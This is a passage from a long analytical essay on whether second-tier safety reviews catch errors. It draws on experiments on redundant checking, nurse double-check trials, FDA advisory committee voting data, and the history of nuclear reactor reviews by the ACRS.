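### Effort when two people share a check

Auditors in Gujarat could lose pay, and officials in Java could be embarrassed or lose an election. People with less at stake often put less effort into a shared task than they would alone, which psychologists call social loafing. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants cross-checked an automated process while doing other tasks, either alone or with a partner. When participants with partners expected only the team's result to count, they found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone, and the two partners together did no better than one person. When they expected individual feedback, they were as careful as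 people working alone, and teams did better than one person.

Those partners worked at the same time, unlike a regulator's two tiers. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, studied checks made one after the other. Volunteers searched 320 blurred images, made to resemble mammograms, for a rare letter E among similar letters. They had to move a sharpening tool over each image, so the computer could record how long they searched and how much of the image they covered. About a third worked alone, and the rest believed they were the first or second inspector in a team.

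In the first experiment, with 60 people in the analysis, second inspectors could not see what the first had marked, and neither inspector slacked off. People working alone found 40 percent of the targets, while pairs found 71 percent between them. The partners' misses were almost independent (the correlation was about 0.07). But people who overlook a letter in a blurry picture mostly just fail to notice it, and two people rarely fail to notice all the same letters. Pairs of engineers who share a mistaken belief about pilots are likely to do much worse, because they would tend to miss the same problems.

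In the second experiment, with 57 people, second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner. A script supplied the marks, labeling every target correctly in the first three quarters of the images and none in the final quarter. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone, but only the difference between first and second inspectors was statistically significant. In the final quarter, second inspectors found about as many targets as people working alone. Pairs again found far more targets than individuals, and hiding the first inspector's marks made little difference to the number pairs found.

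These null results are reassuring but not strong, because Cymek had enough participants to detect only large differences between the groups. Earlier experiments that Cymek summarizes were less encouraging. Second checkers who were doing several tasks at once cut their effort substantially when they could see a reliable partner's ratings. In a document-checking study, second readers spent less time and missed more errors after a very reliable first reader, but not after a less reliable one.

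The ACRS likewise sees the NRC staff's conclusions, which are presumably right most of the time, and second checkers have relaxed under such conditions. But committee members probably have more reason to stay alert than Cymek's volunteers, who earned €20 for looking for letters, because the members have professional reputations and publish their advice.

Nurses are closer to committee members, because they check things that matter in their own jobs. Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026) tested this with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals, in simulations with planted errors. Two nurses checking separately caught 78 percent of the errors, compared with 66 percent for single checks, but took about five minutes longer per set of medicines.

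Two nurses who each caught 66 percent of errors would together catch about 89 percent if their misses were independent. If both nurses in a pair had stayed as careful as they were alone, the pairs' shortfall from that figure would imply a correlation of about 0.5 between their misses. But some of the shortfall came from reduced effort. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 26 percent more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Double-checking brought no benefit for these nurses. Pairs caught 67 percent of errors and single nurses 73 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among experienced nurses, the second check raised detection from 63 to 83 percent.

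This trial most clearly supports the prediction that first reviewers are less careful when they know a second check is coming. Its result for experienced nurses is encouraging for expert committees, whose members tend to be senior, but junior staff may still leave problems for the committee to find.

Other evidence on medicines is mixed. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, identified 13 studies, only three of them randomized, and found too little evidence that double-checking reduces errors. PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them* replied that the two good-quality studies of effectiveness both favored a second check. One of these, *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), used a simulation and found that two nurses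 were better than one at noticing a wrong vial.

Simulations may also overstate the benefits of double-checking, because the researchers make sure that the second check happens. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* reports that interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse interfere with it on real wards. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* found that in children's units that required two signatures, the second check often served mainly to supply the second signature. One nurse saw no point in repeating the whole process for an unchanged dose: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". A committee that must review every license renewal could easily come to see routine reviews the same way.

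## What counts of reviews, votes and delays show

Agency records cover the reactors and drugs that the experiments leave out. They show fairly well how long committee reviews take and how often agencies follow the committees' advice. They are much weaker evidence of how many faults committees catch, because they seldom show what the staff would have done without a committee.

### Time, cost and adopted advice at the ACRS

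The Nuclear Energy Institute, the American industry's trade group, calls ACRS reviews lengthy and often redundant. Bowen and colleagues checked the claim about length using the dates of new-reactor licensing decisions since 2000. The decisions covered six early site permits, eight combined licenses (which let a company both build and operate a plant) and two construction permits. They measured the time from the staff's advanced draft to the committee's report, assuming that the staff would wait for the committee before publishing their final version.

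| | Number issued | Average licensing time | Average ACRS review | ACRS share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early site permits | 6 | 45 months | 2.4 months | 5.3% |
| Combined licenses | 8 | 85 months | 2.5 months | 2.9% |
| Construction permits | 2 | About 19 months | About 2.3 months | 11.3% |

The committee's share of the total time is highest for construction permits, mainly because the NRC issued them quickly. The committee spent only 1.4 months on Hermes 2, but that was nearly 10 percent of the total. If the staff speed up their reviews, the committee's share will rise even if it takes no longer than before.

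This measure could understate or overstate the delay. It leaves out any work that staff did for subcommittee meetings before the draft was ready. It may also include months that caused no delay, if the separate environmental review took longer.

Among the six early site permits, the ACRS recommended action only for Grand Gulf, where it wanted a fuller account of possible explosions on the river. Its reviews of the other five took an average of 1.6 months, and the averages imply that the Grand Gulf review took roughly six months. Bowen and colleagues estimate that the committee accounted for 16 to 24 percent of Grand Gulf's licensing time. The higher figure apparently includes the 3.7 months before the staff's final report. But staff took an average of 2.7 months to finish their reports on the other five sites, where they had no recommendations to answer, so the Grand Gulf recommendation may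 have added only about a month at that stage.

The committee commented more on combined licenses. It made many specific recommendations for Vogtle in Georgia, the first project to receive a combined license for Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor. The applicant revised its application in response to one about uncertainty in measuring the reactor's power. The staff responded to another, about debris inside the containment building, by explaining why they would handle the problem differently. The committee had no recommendations for William States Lee, the fourth AP1000 project to receive a license, which fits the view that it finds less to correct when it reviews a design again.

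The ACRS cost $5.4 million in fiscal 2023 and produced 22 reports, or about $245,000 per report. In fiscal 2014, 2017 and 2020, it produced 29 or 30 reports a year at an average of $183,000 to $217,000 each. These averages cover very different jobs, since certifying a reactor design can take dozens of meetings and reviewing a single technical method may take two. In 2023, the twelve expert members received a total of $836,000, about 15 percent of the budget, while the federal employees who support them cost almost $4 million.

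The budget leaves out the time that NRC project staff and companies spend preparing for meetings, attending them and answering questions. Bowen and colleagues think this time could cost at least as much as the committee itself. They asked the NRC how many staff hours had gone into ACRS reviews of recent construction permits, and the agency replied that it did not have that level of detail. Companies' costs are not public. The dates are good evidence against the claim that ACRS reviews cause long delays, but the total cost of the reviews is still unknown.

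The industry's other complaint, that the reviews are redundant, is harder to check. The ACRS reported that the NRC had fully adopted, or would fully adopt, about 85 percent of its fiscal 2023 recommendations, and the rest in part. Bowen and colleagues take this as a sign that the recommendations were meaningful. The figure does show that the staff took them seriously, but it comes from the committee itself, includes changes that were only promised, and counts a request for clearer wording the same as the discovery of a dangerous flaw. A committee could also reach 85 percent by recommending only what it knew the staff would accept.

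### How often the FDA follows its committees

Researchers have counted far more decisions at the FDA. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, studied 376 meetings with votes on drugs, medical devices and other products from 2008 through 2015. The FDA's action matched the committee's advice 78 percent of the time. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, examined 409 meetings on prescription drugs from 2010 through 2021. By November 2022, the FDA had followed 262 of 298 votes, or 88 percent. Most of the other meetings ended without a vote on any regulatory action.

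The two studies seem to contradict each other about whether the FDA or its advisory committees were stricter. Zhang and colleagues found 83 disagreements, and the FDA was stricter in 62 of them and more lenient in 21, according to Brennan (2019), in *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*. Daval and colleagues found that when the FDA and a committee disagreed, the FDA had usually approved a drug the committee had voted against. The results differ mainly because Zhang and colleagues stopped counting one year after each vote. Daval and colleagues calculated their results for new drugs both with and without that cutoff.

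| Votes on new drugs, 2010–2021 | One year after the vote | By November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable votes the FDA followed | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Unfavorable votes the FDA followed | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| All votes the FDA followed | 185 of 215 (86%) | 182 of 207 (88%) |
| Disagreements in which the FDA was stricter | 22 of 30 | 5 of 25 |

The second column omits eight votes that a later vote on the same drug replaced. The FDA looks stricter than its committees after one year but more lenient by November 2022, because by then it had approved most of the drugs it first held back after favorable votes and a third of those with unfavorable votes.

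Among drugs that eventually won approval, the median wait was 74 days after a favorable committee vote and 700 days after an unfavorable one. Companies had time during the longer waits to produce new evidence, so many of the late approvals did not really overrule the committee. The FDA more clearly overruled it on two cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib. Committee members voted to wait for the results of further trials, and the FDA approved both drugs before the results arrived.

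When new evidence arrived, the FDA seldom asked the committee to review the drug again. Only eight of the new drugs had a second vote. Six of these had an unfavorable first vote and a favorable second one, and the FDA approved all eight. For most of the other drugs approved after an unfavorable vote, the committee never got to say whether the new evidence resolved its objection.

Genevieve Kanter, a health policy researcher, thinks the lopsided result shows what the FDA wants to know from its committees. *FDA follows most adcomm recommendations, study says* (Craven, 2023) quotes her version of the question: "What is preventing this drug from being approved right now?" Her reading is plausible for the November 2022 figures, but the one-year figures would suggest that the FDA was looking for reasons to wait.

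Zhang and colleagues found 78 percent agreement, while Daval and colleagues later found 88 percent. Longer follow-up explains little of this gap, since it raised the rate among new drugs in the later study only from 86 to 88 percent. Votes on safety measures, such as new warnings or the withdrawal of a product, explain more. In the earlier study, the FDA did not follow 13 of 27 such votes within a year, compared with only 3 of 26 in the later study, which allowed more time. With the later study's rate for safety votes, the earlier study's overall figure would have been about 81 percent. The rest of the gap probably comes from the different years, the inclusion of devices in the earlier study, and how each team reduced a meeting with several questions to a single yes or no.

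In 12 of the 13 disagreements over safety votes that Zhang and colleagues found, the committee wanted a safety measure that the FDA had not imposed a year later. So the FDA was usually stricter than its committees about approving products, but not about acting on dangers in products already on sale, a difference the overall rates obscure.

Earlier studies found similar rates. *FDA Advisory Committee Outcomes* (Ma, Singh and colleagues) examined 63 direct votes on whether to approve a new drug between 2001 and 2010. The FDA agreed with the committees 87 percent of the time, approving 43 of the 49 drugs they endorsed and holding back 12 of the other 14. *FDA Advisory Committees* (Zuckerman, 2006) used a smaller sample from 1998 to 2005 and found that the FDA approved every drug the committees recommended except one, which its maker withdrew. It also approved 4 of the 11 they voted against.

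Zuckerman called many of the committees "rubber stamps". Her best evidence came from the transcripts, in which members often criticized a product's studies severely and then voted for it anyway. That suggests the members felt pressure to approve, but it also means that votes are a poor record of what committees noticed. If a member votes yes but persuades the FDA to add a warning, for example, a vote count will show only agreement. Audrey Zhang likewise told Brennan that her own study could not capture members' hesitation. *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members* examines cases in which members of the cancer drugs committee struggled to choose between yes and no.

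Zhang and colleagues also found that the FDA was more likely to disagree with a committee whose members were divided. Media coverage, speeches by members of the public and committee members' conflicts of interest made no detectable difference. This is weak evidence against the theory that advice gets its influence from publicity. But the study compared public meetings that drew more or less attention, so it cannot show how the FDA would treat advice given in private.

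### Fewer drugs reach a committee

While the agreement rate stayed fairly steady, the number of meetings fell. Daval and colleagues counted 50 meetings on drugs in 2012 and 18 a year in 2020 and 2021. The share of newly approved drugs that had gone to a committee fell from 55 percent in 2010 to 6 percent in 2021, when the FDA consulted committees on three of the 50 new drugs it approved.

The share of new drugs sent to an advisory committee was unusually high before it fell. *Building Public Trust in Scientific Decision Making through Expert Advisory Committees* (Daval and Kesselheim, 2023) reports a peak of 59 percent in 2011, compared with 44 percent for drugs approved from 1985 to 2006. Ma and colleagues found 33 percent for 2001 to 2005, and another count found 24 percent for 2000 to mid-2006. The peak came a few years after Congress passed the refer-or-explain rule for new active ingredients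 in 2007. The 2021 share was only a quarter of the lowest of the earlier figures, 24 percent.

More recent counts show no recovery. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* reports that the investment bank Jefferies counted an average of 12 meetings a year from 2021 to 2024 and seven in 2025. Jefferies found only five meetings in 2020, so it evidently counts more narrowly than Daval and colleagues, and the two series cannot be combined. The FDA approved 46 new drugs in 2025 (Eglovitch 2026, *CDER approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, half for rare diseases*). If all seven meetings had concerned drugs on that list, about 15 percent of the approved drugs would have had a meeting. The true share was lower, because the FDA rejected at least one of the seven drugs.

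The FDA went against its committees in three of those seven cases, approving two drugs after unfavorable votes and rejecting one after a favorable vote. Jefferies put the disagreement rate for 2020 to 2024 at 16 percent. At that rate, three or more disagreements in seven meetings would happen by chance about 9 percent of the time. The 2025 figure is therefore worth tracking but doesn't prove that the rate has changed.

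Some FDA leaders have wanted to stop using committees for individual drugs. In September 2025, George Tidmarsh, then the FDA's top drug regulator, called such meetings redundant and a lot of work for both sides. He later seemed to back away from this view and then left the agency, but Jefferies noted that no new meetings had followed by early January. The committees still exist, and the FDA (2026) announced a nationwide drive in September 2026 to recruit members.

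Because the FDA does not have to explain a drop in referrals, outsiders can only guess at the cause. Daval and colleagues list the cost of meetings, greater selectivity, more reliance on the FDA's own reviews and disruption from the pandemic as possible causes. The pandemic cannot be the main cause, because by the end of 2019 the FDA had already approved more than 100 new drugs in two years with almost no committee meetings (Citeline, *US FDA's Breakneck Approval Pace Clashes With Advisory Committee Mandate*).

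In Endpoints News' *Where did all the FDA adcomms go*, Joseph Daval raised the possibility that the agency avoids meetings when it wants to approve a drug and fears an unfavorable vote. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of earlier research, likewise treats the decline in meetings as a sign that the FDA is strategic about seeking outside advice. If the FDA were increasingly avoiding votes it might lose, the share of favorable votes should have risen as meetings became rarer. There is little sign of this. Committees favored the drug in 78 percent of the votes that Ma and colleagues studied from 2001 to 2010, and in 68 percent of the new-drug votes that Daval and colleagues studied from 2010 to 2021. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* found 69 percent for the last five of those years,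 including some votes on safety measures. The drugs may have changed over these years, so this is only weak evidence against Daval's suspicion.

### Why an agreement rate does not measure detection

Daval and colleagues offer three explanations for the high agreement rate. Committees may persuade the FDA, they may correctly predict what the FDA would have done anyway, or the FDA may organize the meetings to favor the decision it wants. A second-tier body is useful for catching staff errors only if committees persuade the FDA in a fair number of cases, and the agreement rate can't be used to tell whether they do, because it would be the same under all three explanations.

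Two hypothetical committees each review 100 applications. The useful committee often disagrees with the staff, and the agency usually sides with the committee. The idle committee copies the staff's conclusion in 88 cases and votes more or less at random in the other 12, where the agency ignores its votes.

| Out of 100 applications | Useful committee | Idle committee |
|---|---|---|
| Committee agrees with staff, and agency follows both | 68 | 88 |
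| Committee disagrees with staff, and agency follows committee | 20 | 0 |
| Committee disagrees with staff, and agency follows staff | 12 | 12 |
| Agreement rate | 88% | 88% |
| Decisions the committee changed | 20 | 0 |

Changing decisions is not enough either, because the committee has to be right. Suppose that it changes *F* yes-or-no decisions and that later evidence supports it in a share *r* of them. Each correct change removes an error and each mistaken change adds one, so the net number of errors removed is

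*rF* − (1 − *r*)*F* = (2*r* − 1)*F*.

If the useful committee is right in 15 of its 20 changes, *r* is 0.75 and the agency makes 10 fewer errors. If it is right in half of them, the number of errors stays the same, and if it is right in a quarter, the agency makes 10 more. The agreement rate is 88 percent in all three cases. The formula also treats all errors as equally bad, but delaying a good drug and approving a dangerous one are not.

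Committees can be too lenient. Fidler (2026) reports, in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*, that in July 2026 an FDA panel narrowly backed broader use of four peptides, a victory for Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., despite little substantive evidence that they were safe or effective. If the FDA follows that advice, a future study of how often the agency agrees with its panels will count this case as agreement.

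It is hard to tell from votes whether the FDA arranges committees to suit itself. The agency adds temporary members for particular meetings, and they cast about half of all votes from 2017 to 2021. In the study of temporary members, their majority view matched the FDA's action in 88 percent of meetings, compared with 81 percent for permanent members. That difference could easily be due to chance. Even if it is real, it might only mean that the temporary members knew more about the disease in question.

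### Where committees departed from the staff

The vote studies compare committee votes with the agency's final action, which comes after the staff have heard the committee. A better measure would record what the staff recommended before the meeting, how the committee voted, and which of the two later evidence supported. Nobody appears to have published such a count.

In *Federal Advisory Committees, Policy Expertise, and the Approval of Drugs*, Lavertu and Weimer (2011) studied FDA decisions on drugs and devices from 1997 to 2006. They found that when a larger proportion of committee members voted yes, the FDA was more likely to approve the product and did so sooner. We would expect this pattern if the votes influenced the FDA. But strong trial results persuade committee members, FDA staff and agency leaders alike, so some of this pattern would appear even if nobody at the FDA looked at the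 vote. Lavertu and Weimer also studied the FDA's decision to consult a committee, but had the data to do so only for approved products.

Anyone recording the staff's position will often find more than one. *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration Regarding Approval* counted 155 disagreements over new drugs from 2011 to 2015. Most were between specialists in different fields or involved the agency's leaders. Only 12 concerned whether to approve the drug at all, and in 11 of those the FDA approved it with a condition, such as a further study or a plan to manage its risks. If the statisticians want to reject a drug, the physicians want to approve it, and the committee votes no, the committee has overruled one group of staff and supported another. Its vote may still have been valuable if the statisticians were about to lose the argument.

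The missing count could be made, though it would take a lot of work. For each drug, a researcher could code the staff's view from their briefing paper, record the vote, and check whether trials or injuries over the next several years supported the objections. Combined briefing papers, such as the one for aducanumab, would make the coding harder.

The reactor records are more helpful here, because each ACRS letter responds to a written staff draft. The committee asked the staff for action on one of the six early site permits, neither of the two construction permits, and at least three of the eight combined licenses, which is at least a quarter of these cases. It mostly requested further analysis, clearer findings or better guidance rather than objecting to issuing the license. It is almost impossible to establish from outcomes whether the committee was right, because serious reactor accidents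 are so rare that a plant could run for its whole life with the fault uncorrected and never have one.

At least one study has looked at outcomes for drugs. The political scientist Susan Moffitt examined new drugs that the FDA approved between 1986 and 2009. According to Daval and Kesselheim's summary, drugs that had gone to a committee had fewer safety problems after reaching the market if the committee's members had few or no conflicts of interest. This finding is more impressive if the FDA tends to send riskier drugs to committees, because those drugs would be expected to have more problems. But it is only an association, and the drugs may have been safer because the FDA's own reviewers also paid them more attention.

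### Selection and anticipation

FDA regulations prioritize drugs for committee review if they have serious safety hazards, a narrow margin of benefit over risk, or major controversy around them. Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the agency quoted by Daval and Kesselheim, notes that observers often see the FDA calling committees for its harder cases. Committees endorsed roughly three-quarters of the drugs they reviewed, about the same share as the agency approved overall, so Ma and colleagues saw no sign that the FDA was screening out clear approvals or clear rejections. But two groups of drugs can have the same approval rate and still differ greatly in how hard they are to judge.

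How cases are selected matters more when fewer are referred. Suppose that staff accepted too little evidence for five of the 50 new drugs approved in 2021. Three drugs chosen at random would include, on average, 0.3 of those five. The committees might have seen three of the five if the FDA had sent the drugs it found most doubtful, or none if it had avoided likely defeats. We can't tell which happened from the committees' record on the three drugs they saw. We could find out by sending a committee a random sample of ordinary cases, because the results would apply to the cases it normally doesn't see.

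The ACRS has largely avoided this problem because its reviews of new reactors and license renewals have been compulsory. The staff had approved 89 renewals by July 2025, each with a committee review. Ending compulsory referral would remove the check and deprive researchers of their least selective set of cases.

Even when referral is compulsory, a committee's influence can also be hidden because staff anticipate its questions. If NRC staff expect the ACRS to ask about explosions on a nearby river, they can ask the company for the analysis first. The committee then has nothing to recommend, and its review appears to have changed nothing. Members may also raise a problem in a subcommittee meeting while the staff are still writing, and the staff may fix it before the draft appears. After 53 hours of subcommittee meetings on Hermes, the committee asked for no changes in its letter. The count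 of recommendations would be zero whether members had resolved a dozen problems in those meetings or none. Comparing transcripts of the open meetings with successive drafts could show which problems members raised first.

A committee can also help staff by agreeing with them. Richard Pazdur, who headed the FDA's cancer center, said companies tend to hear "what they want to hear" when they meet with the review team, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. An unfavorable vote is much harder to misunderstand. If reviewers have been telling a company for two years that its trial is too weak, a public vote that backs them up may stop the company from wearing them down. A second tier is supposed to help keep staff from giving in to companies, but a count of how often committees disagree with staff would not include cases like this.

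## Reactor cases: what second reviews caught and missed

Individual cases can sometimes show what the ACRS contributed, which is unclear from counts of its recommendations. For each case we need to know what the staff had accepted, who noticed the fault, what the committee said publicly and what changed. The staff's position is easy to overlook because histories of the committee tend to start when the committee speaks up. But if members raise a danger before the staff have decided, they have helped with the review without correcting the staff.

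### The Fermi reactor

In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a reactor on Lake Erie, about thirty miles from both Detroit and Toledo. The plant, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, would be a fast breeder, a type that can make at least as much nuclear fuel as it uses. Its coolant would be liquid sodium, which can burn or explode if it touches air or water. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had one small experimental breeder, in Idaho, and part of its core had melted during a test less than two months earlier.

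Mazuzan and Walker (1984) tell the story from the AEC's records in *Controlling the Atom*. The AEC had only recently set up a staff to evaluate reactor hazards, so the ACRS did much of the work that first-tier reviewers do today. Its members began meeting with the company in March 1955, ten months before the application. On June 6, 1956, the committee sent the AEC's general manager a unanimous letter. The members wrote that they knew of nothing that showed the reactor to be unsafe at that site, but that there was "insufficient information available at this time" to give assurance that it could run there without endangering the public.

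The committee wanted proof that the chain reaction would slow down as the reactor heated up, because the reaction in the Idaho reactor had sometimes sped up instead. It wanted experiments on whether melted fuel could collect into a new critical mass and break open the containment building. It also urged the AEC to put more effort into a larger experimental breeder, the only one that could provide operating experience before Fermi was due to start.

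Members agreed on the letter but differed in how optimistic they were. Harvey Brooks, the Harvard professor who led the subcommittee on fast reactors, belonged to a hopeful minority but still thought the lack of a prototype was a serious argument against licensing the plant. He wrote that new designs always brought surprises, many of which could be "matters of apparently trivial detail".

The AEC treated the letter as an internal document. On June 28 its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a House subcommittee that the company would break ground on August 8 and that he planned to attend, although the AEC had not yet decided whether to grant a permit. The next day Commissioner Thomas Murray read the letter's conclusions into the record to support a request for more research money. Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC, then asked for the full letter.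 The AEC sent it but asked him to keep it confidential, and Anderson's staff sent it back. The AEC refused to give the letter to the governor of Michigan.

Meanwhile the company promised to carry out many of the tests the ACRS had recommended. The AEC's staff agreed that nobody could yet say the reactor would be safe to operate. But they thought the company could solve the problems before it needed an operating license, and recommended a construction permit. In early August the commissioners approved the permit 3 to 1, with Murray against and the fifth commissioner, John von Neumann, absent because of illness. They called it "conditional" and left the split vote out of the press release. Harold Vance, who voted for it, acknowledged that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit before a company had met reasonable safety requirements.

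Critics in Congress thought the AEC had ignored its own experts. Rogers McCullough, who chaired the expert committee, told the commissioners that his views had not changed, but a week later he wrote to his colleagues that the AEC had not gone against their advice. He called the permit "temporarily a happy solution", because the AEC had tied it to more research. The staff and the committee largely agreed on what was unknown but disagreed about how likely the research was to succeed. The commissioners had to decide whether construction could start before anyone knew. Letting it start was risky, because a regulator will find it harder to refuse a license once a company has spent millions of dollars on the plant.

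Anderson's staff spent the following months studying how the AEC licensed reactors. The AEC argued against publishing ACRS reports. Its licensing chief, Harold Price, expected ACRS members to be less candid if the reports were published, and Commissioner Willard Libby feared that good experts would leave. Vance came to favor giving Congress the reports it had asked for. He said that if the AEC withheld them, the public would have to rely on the AEC alone to judge whether a reactor was safe.

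Anderson got his proposals enacted by adding them to the Price-Anderson bill, which provided government indemnity for reactor accidents. The AEC wanted the bill badly enough to accept them. Insurers and the reactor manufacturer General Electric supported them. The law, which President Eisenhower signed in September 1957, gave the ACRS a statutory basis, required it to review every power reactor application, and made its reports on those applications public. Representative Chet Holifield also proposed barring the AEC from issuing a license after an unfavorable report, but the House overwhelmingly rejected the idea.

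Three labor unions challenged the Fermi permit and lost in the Supreme Court in 1961. In October 1966, less than a year after the plant received its operating license, fuel in two of its 103 assemblies partly melted. Walker (1992), in *Containing the Atom*, reports that two pieces of zirconium had broken loose and blocked the flow of sodium. Designers had added the zirconium to spread out molten fuel after an accident, and the construction drawings did not show it. The accident did not seriously threaten the public. Brooks had been right about trivial details, but the committee had asked for experiments on other dangers. The accident also did not test the staff's belief that the containment building could withstand a serious meltdown.

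### Containment, control rods and pressure vessels

Admirers of the ACRS often cite two early successes. At Piqua, Ohio, the AEC was considering a small reactor cooled by an organic liquid. In 1959 the ACRS said it could not consider the project free of undue public hazard without a more substantial containment system, and according to Bowen and colleagues the applicant accepted this. In its 1964 report on the Connecticut Yankee plant, the committee called for a study of what would happen if pressure inside the reactor shot out a control rod. Control rods hold back the chain reaction by absorbing neutrons, so suddenly losing one could cause a power surge. Later designs either limited how much any one rod could affect the reaction or added a mechanical restraint.

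The committee stated both concerns in its reports, and both led to equipment changes. It is not clear in either case that the staff had already accepted the weaker design. Nuclear News' *The enduring legacy of ACRS* (2023), a favorable history, explains that early reviews lacked the written guidance that came later and depended on the engineering judgment of staff who worked closely with the committee. So the staff and the committee may well have found some of these faults together.

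Consultants disagreed about how high a tsunami might reach at the site of a reactor proposed for Malibu, California. In a 1964 report, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) left that question open and advised putting the emergency power supplies high enough to stay dry and waterproofing the vital electrical systems. Opponents contested the project, partly over its earthquake design, and the plant was never built.

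The prevailing view before the committee spoke is better documented for pressure vessels, the thick steel containers around reactor cores. Experts had thought a major rupture was too unlikely to plan for, so they designed no safeguards against one. In 1965 Commonwealth Edison proposed a second reactor at Dresden, Illinois, much larger than any the AEC had yet licensed. David Okrent, a physicist on the ACRS, pressed the company and General Electric about a rupture. A General Electric representative conceded that the containment building could not withstand a complete break.

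The committee approved the reactor because the site was fairly remote, but in November 1965 it also sent the AEC a general letter asking for better inspection of vessels and for designs that could cope with a rupture. The AEC released the letter with a statement defending its research program. Industry representatives were angrier, and one complained that the committee could "just think, opine" while companies always had to prove things.

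AEC staff followed the advice on inspection. In 1967 they issued detailed guidelines on making and testing vessels, and the engineering society that wrote the industry's code eventually adopted a number of them. By July 1968 the committee was satisfied that manufacturing and inspection had greatly improved. It had made less progress with its request for designs that could survive a rupture, which would have been more expensive. This is a fairly strong case for the committee, because its members publicly challenged the staff's and industry's reliance on a published code before a vessel failed.

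### The letter the committee withheld in 1966

The clearest example of a second review catching a problem came the following year. Commonwealth Edison wanted to build a third reactor at Dresden, and Consolidated Edison wanted a second at Indian Point, north of New York City. The AEC's staff had approved both proposals with few reservations. The third Dresden reactor was identical to the second, and one committee member expected "a very easy time".

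In June 1966, members asked what would happen if a large reactor lost its cooling water and its emergency cooling also failed. Experts had expected a smaller reactor's containment building to hold even if the core melted. But manufacturers had made reactors more powerful without enlarging the buildings to match. Molten fuel might melt through the vessel and the concrete floor, or set off an explosion that broke the building open. Neither the companies nor the manufacturers had a satisfactory answer.

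Both manufacturers improved their emergency cooling. General Electric added a system to flood the core at both new Dresden reactors. For Indian Point, Westinghouse proposed two independent flooding systems and a water-cooled "core catcher" to collect molten fuel. The committee agreed to support the two plants, but some members did so on the understanding that it would also write to the AEC about the wider danger. The draft letter called for a vigorous research program and for designs that could withstand a meltdown even if emergency cooling failed.

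The commissioners asked the committee not to send the letter. Opponents were already fighting the Indian Point reactor, and the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, feared the letter's effect on the industry. He offered a task force instead. Several members protested, but the committee agreed because it feared that acting hastily would support critics who already called it overly cautious. The 1957 law had made the committee's reports on applications public, but this was a general letter, which the committee could decide not to send.

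Besides its chairman, William Ergen, the task force had six members from industry and five from laboratories and institutes that the AEC funded. Ergen warned the ACRS that the report might be too optimistic. Even so, the report, published in October 1967, was the first official publication to acknowledge that a meltdown might break open the containment building. The AEC's press release gave no hint of this finding, and the agency withdrew the number that would have made the report easier to order.

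Walker also gives the staff's side, which was reasonable. They thought a meltdown with failed emergency cooling was very unlikely, and that making the cooling more reliable would do more good than designing for its failure. But they had been ready to approve both plants with less emergency cooling than the committee obtained. They later advised the owners of older plants, some of which had almost no emergency cooling, to check as a priority whether theirs was adequate. The committee quickly improved the equipment at particular plants, but the public had to wait more than a year for an explanation of the danger.

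Other concerns took far longer to resolve. In January 1969 an ACRS consultant asked what would happen if a reactor had a routine problem and its control rods failed to shut it down. The committee soon recommended studies of the problem at new plants. The NRC did not adopt a rule on the problem until 1984, the year after automatic shutdown failed twice at the Salem plant in New Jersey.

The committee has also found problems with proposed remedies. After a pipe break, a reactor recirculates spilled water through screens, which loose insulation can clog. According to Nuclear News, the ACRS was the first to recognize that installing larger screens, an obvious remedy, might let more fiber through and cause problems downstream.

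### A dissent from inside the staff

A steam generator passes heat from a reactor's radioactive water to clean water through thousands of thin metal tubes. If a tube breaks, radioactive water can escape outside the containment building. In 1995 the NRC staff agreed to let some plants keep certain cracked tubes in service if the signal from an electrical probe stayed below a set voltage. Joram Hopenfeld, an engineer at the NRC, objected through the agency's formal process for dissent.

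In July 2000, five months after a tube failed at Indian Point, the head of the NRC staff asked the ACRS to judge the technical arguments. The ACRS's *Differing Professional Opinion on Steam Generator Tube Integrity* (2001) describes what followed. Four members and an outside expert from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology formed a panel, helped by three consultants the staff had hired. The panel met for five days in October and heard from Hopenfeld and staff who disagreed with him. The full committee endorsed the panel's conclusions and recommendations and published them as a report.

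The staff had accepted the disputed practice, but one of their own engineers, Hopenfeld, had seen the problem. The committee gave him a hearing before people who did not work for his managers. Its recommendations led the staff to draw up an action plan, which the committee reviewed in *NRC Action Plan to Address the Differing Professional Opinion Issues* (ACRS, 2001). In November 2004 the committee was still writing to the staff about how the tubes would behave in a severe accident (ACRS, 2004). The plan is good evidence that Hopenfeld's objections deserved more work, although it does not mean that he was right about all of them.

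The staff also chose to ask the committee. A manager who feared its answer could have appointed an internal panel instead, and the committee might never have taken up the dispute.

### Boron in the NuScale reactor

NuScale Power, an American company, designed a small reactor that cools itself in an emergency without pumps. Its water contains boron, which absorbs neutrons and restrains the chain reaction. When the water boils, most of the boron stays behind and the steam condenses into nearly pure water. This water could collect in the downcomer, the space through which water flows down around the core. If it then entered the core, the chain reaction could restart.

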